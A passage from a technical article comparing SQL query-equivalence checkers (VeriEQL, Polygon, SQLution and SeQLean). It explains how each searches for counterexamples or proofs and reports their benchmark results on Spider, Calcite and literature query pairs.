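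| VeriEQL | search | gives a solver one formula for all small tables | covers tables up to a fixed number of rows |
| Polygon | search | gives a solver a series of smaller formulas | covers tables up to a fixed number of rows |

QED can't prove that an average equals the sum divided by the count, because its restriction leaves it without the definition of an average. SQLSolver can't return a counterexample, so when its proof fails, the queries may be different or the proof may have been too hard.

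The two search tools return tables that anybody can load into a database to confirm the difference. *Polygon* (Zhao, Wang and Wang, 2025) gives an example of two queries meant to list each invoice with its customer's name and number of contacts. The first query counts each customer's contacts before it joins the invoices, while the second joins everything first. If two customers share an email address, the second query counts some contacts twice.

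VeriEQL took 132 seconds to find this on the full version of the example. It first checked all tables with at most one row, where the queries agree, and then all tables with at most two. The solver spent 121 seconds on the formula for the second case because it had to account for every way the rows could match and form groups.

Polygon fixes some of these choices in advance. With two customers and two contacts there are four possible pairs, each of which matches or doesn't, giving 16 patterns. Polygon picks one, such as "only the first customer and the second contact match", and gives the solver the much smaller formula for that pattern. If there is no solution, Polygon works out which choices conflicted and tries others. In the example, Z3 solved the formula for a successful pattern in 0.02 seconds. Zhao and colleagues tested Polygon on 24,455 benchmarks and report a median time of 0.1 seconds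 for the query pairs it proved different.

A bounded checker's limit on table size can make its verdict misleading. Gadgil and colleagues compared a query that returns groups with at least three rows with one that returns nothing. A checker limited to two rows per table reported "EQUIVALENT", but the verdict changed when the limit was raised to three. Two other queries, which selected weather stations with more than 150 rainy days, were equivalent, but the checker had confirmed this only on tables too small for any station to qualify.

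According to Ding and colleagues, search tools return "equivalent" by default when they run out of time, so that result doesn't always mean the two conditions agree. Anyone who uses such a tool to check an agent's description should record the limit it reached and whether it finished.

### SQLution

Ding and colleagues' tool, SQLution, also searches for counterexamples, but it represents a query more compactly. A *U-expression* gives, for any row, the number of times that row appears in the result. As before, [q] stands for 1 if q is true and 0 if it is false. Leave out the cutoff and the columns from `schools.csv`, and let applicants(a) be the number of times row a appears in the applicants' file. The script and the description then become:

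```text
script:       f(a) = applicants(a) × [E(a)]
                     × (sum over s of schools(s) × [s has a's school_id])

description:  g(a) = applicants(a) × [D(a)]
```

A filter multiplies by 1 or 0, and the sum counts the matching rows in the schools table. The queries differ if f(a) ≠ g(a) for some row a. If there were no join, the two row queries from the beginning would be enough to check this. The join can also make the results differ, because the sum is 0 for a school missing from the table and 2 for a school listed twice.

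The sum is a problem for the solver because s ranges over every possible row. SQLution therefore limits the number of distinct rows in each table. If `schools` has at most two distinct rows, s₁ and s₂, every other row contributes zero and the sum reduces to two terms. SQLution has to use the same s₁ and s₂ wherever a query refers to the table. If each sum had its own rows, the solver could treat the table as empty in one query and full in the other, and report a difference that doesn't exist.

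SQLution limits the number of distinct rows in a table, so a row may still appear any number of times. With a limit of one, VeriEQL and Polygon check tables with a single row, where `SELECT school_id FROM applicants` and `SELECT DISTINCT school_id FROM applicants` agree. SQLution also checks a table with that row twice, where the queries differ because `DISTINCT` removes the repeat.

SQLution's formulas are also smaller. In one example, the first query combines hotels with fewer than four stars and hotels below a certain price, and the second returns only the first group. SQLution's formula has 26 parts, while the older method of listing symbolic rows needs 179.

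Counts alone can't express an order, so SQLution replaces a `LIMIT` with a count of the rows that rank higher, much as the condition for the top fifty did. This works only if no two rows share the value that determines the order, because SQL doesn't specify which of two tied rows comes first. SQLution therefore doesn't handle the applicants' shortlist, where two people can have the same score.

For the main test, Ding and colleagues used Spider, a benchmark in which a language model has to turn questions into SQL. They paired each query from a system called DAIL-SQL with the benchmark's own answer. Of 1,034 pairs, they discarded 37 because the order was ambiguous. Of the remaining 997, they classified 726 as equivalent and 271 as different. The table shows how many of the 271 each tool proved different, by the limit on table size:

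| Tool | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLution | 191 | 257 | 265 | 269 |
| Polygon | 105 | 138 | 140 | 140 |
| VeriEQL | 70 | 79 | 81 | 81 |

SQLution found the last two differences at a limit of ten, so someone who had stopped at four would have taken both pairs for equivalent. Most of SQLution's lead over Polygon comes from supporting more of SQL, such as `INTERSECT` and `EXCEPT`, which Polygon can't process. Polygon could process 162 of the 271 pairs but missed the difference in 22 of those. On pairs that both tools could prove different, the median time was 8 milliseconds for SQLution and 47 for Polygon.

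The classification came partly from existing checkers. Where no checker gave a definite answer, Ding and colleagues inspected the queries by hand, so a pair would count as "equivalent" if they overlooked a subtle difference. In a second test, they had a language model change one query in each of 127 equivalent pairs. SQLution proved 110 of these pairs different, Polygon 84 and VeriEQL 55. The 17 that SQLution missed use features it doesn't support, including window functions, which compute values such as a person's rank within their school.

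### SeQLean

SeQLean aims for proofs that hold for tables of any size. It is built on Lean, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs, which has a small central program that checks every step of a proof. SeQLean represents a table as a finite set of rows and a query as a function on such sets. It tries several proof methods in turn, starting with the one that needs the least computation. If they all fail, it can use a language model to generate a proof. SeQLean accepts the proof only if Lean's check passes, so a mistake by the language model can waste time but can't cause a false proof to be accepted.

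Lean also comes with a large library of proved mathematics. In one example, a query keeps only the groups in which the average of x² is at least the square of the average of x. Every group passes, because the difference between the two is the variance, which is never negative. SeQLean uses this to prove that the filter has no effect. VeriEQL could confirm it only for tables of up to three rows, and QED couldn't prove it.

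The assumptions that users can declare may also link two tables. For the applicants, the one that matters is that every school code appears in the schools table:

```text
HYPOTHESIS known_school : applicants FOREIGN school_id -> schools school_id
```

With this assumption, selecting only people whose school is in `schools` is the same as selecting everyone. Without it, one applicant and an empty schools table are a counterexample. Other checkers also accept such assumptions, but only from a fixed list. Gadgil and colleagues wrote sixteen pairs of queries that are equivalent only under some assumption. In six cases, even VeriEQL, which has the longest list, could not express the assumption, for example that a stored total always equals quantity times price.

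SeQLean can also report which assumptions a proof needs. It starts with a list of candidates, tries removing them one at a time, and keeps only those the proof fails without. For each of these, it looks for tables that break the equivalence. An employer could use such a result directly, because it would amount to "the description is correct if every applicant's school is in the file". The final list may not be the shortest possible, since it can depend on the order of removal.

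SeQLean treats tables as sets, so it doesn't distinguish one copy of a row from two. It would therefore miss the repeated applicants that a duplicate entry in `schools.csv` produces. It also rejects queries with `LIMIT` and ignores the order of the result, so it can't compare shortlists.

Gadgil and colleagues tested SeQLean on two collections of query pairs:

| Collection | Pairs | Proved equivalent | Proved different | Resolved |
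|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcite | 397 | 112 | 0 | 28% |
| Literature | 64 | 27 | 15 | 66% |

The language model contributed three of the proofs and seven of the counterexamples. SeQLean couldn't read the SQL in 136 of the open Calcite pairs and ran out of time on another 128. It tried all its methods without success on only 21, so weak proof methods don't explain most of the open pairs.

The zero for Calcite replaces 15 counterexamples that SeQLean found and Gadgil and colleagues later withdrew. None of the 15 was among the four Calcite pairs that are really different. Lean had correctly confirmed that the two functions differed, but the functions didn't match the original SQL problem. In particular, the search ignored keys and other constraints on the tables. On the same collection, VeriEQL returned four counterexamples with these constraints switched on, all of them real, and 23 with them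 switched off, only one of which was real.
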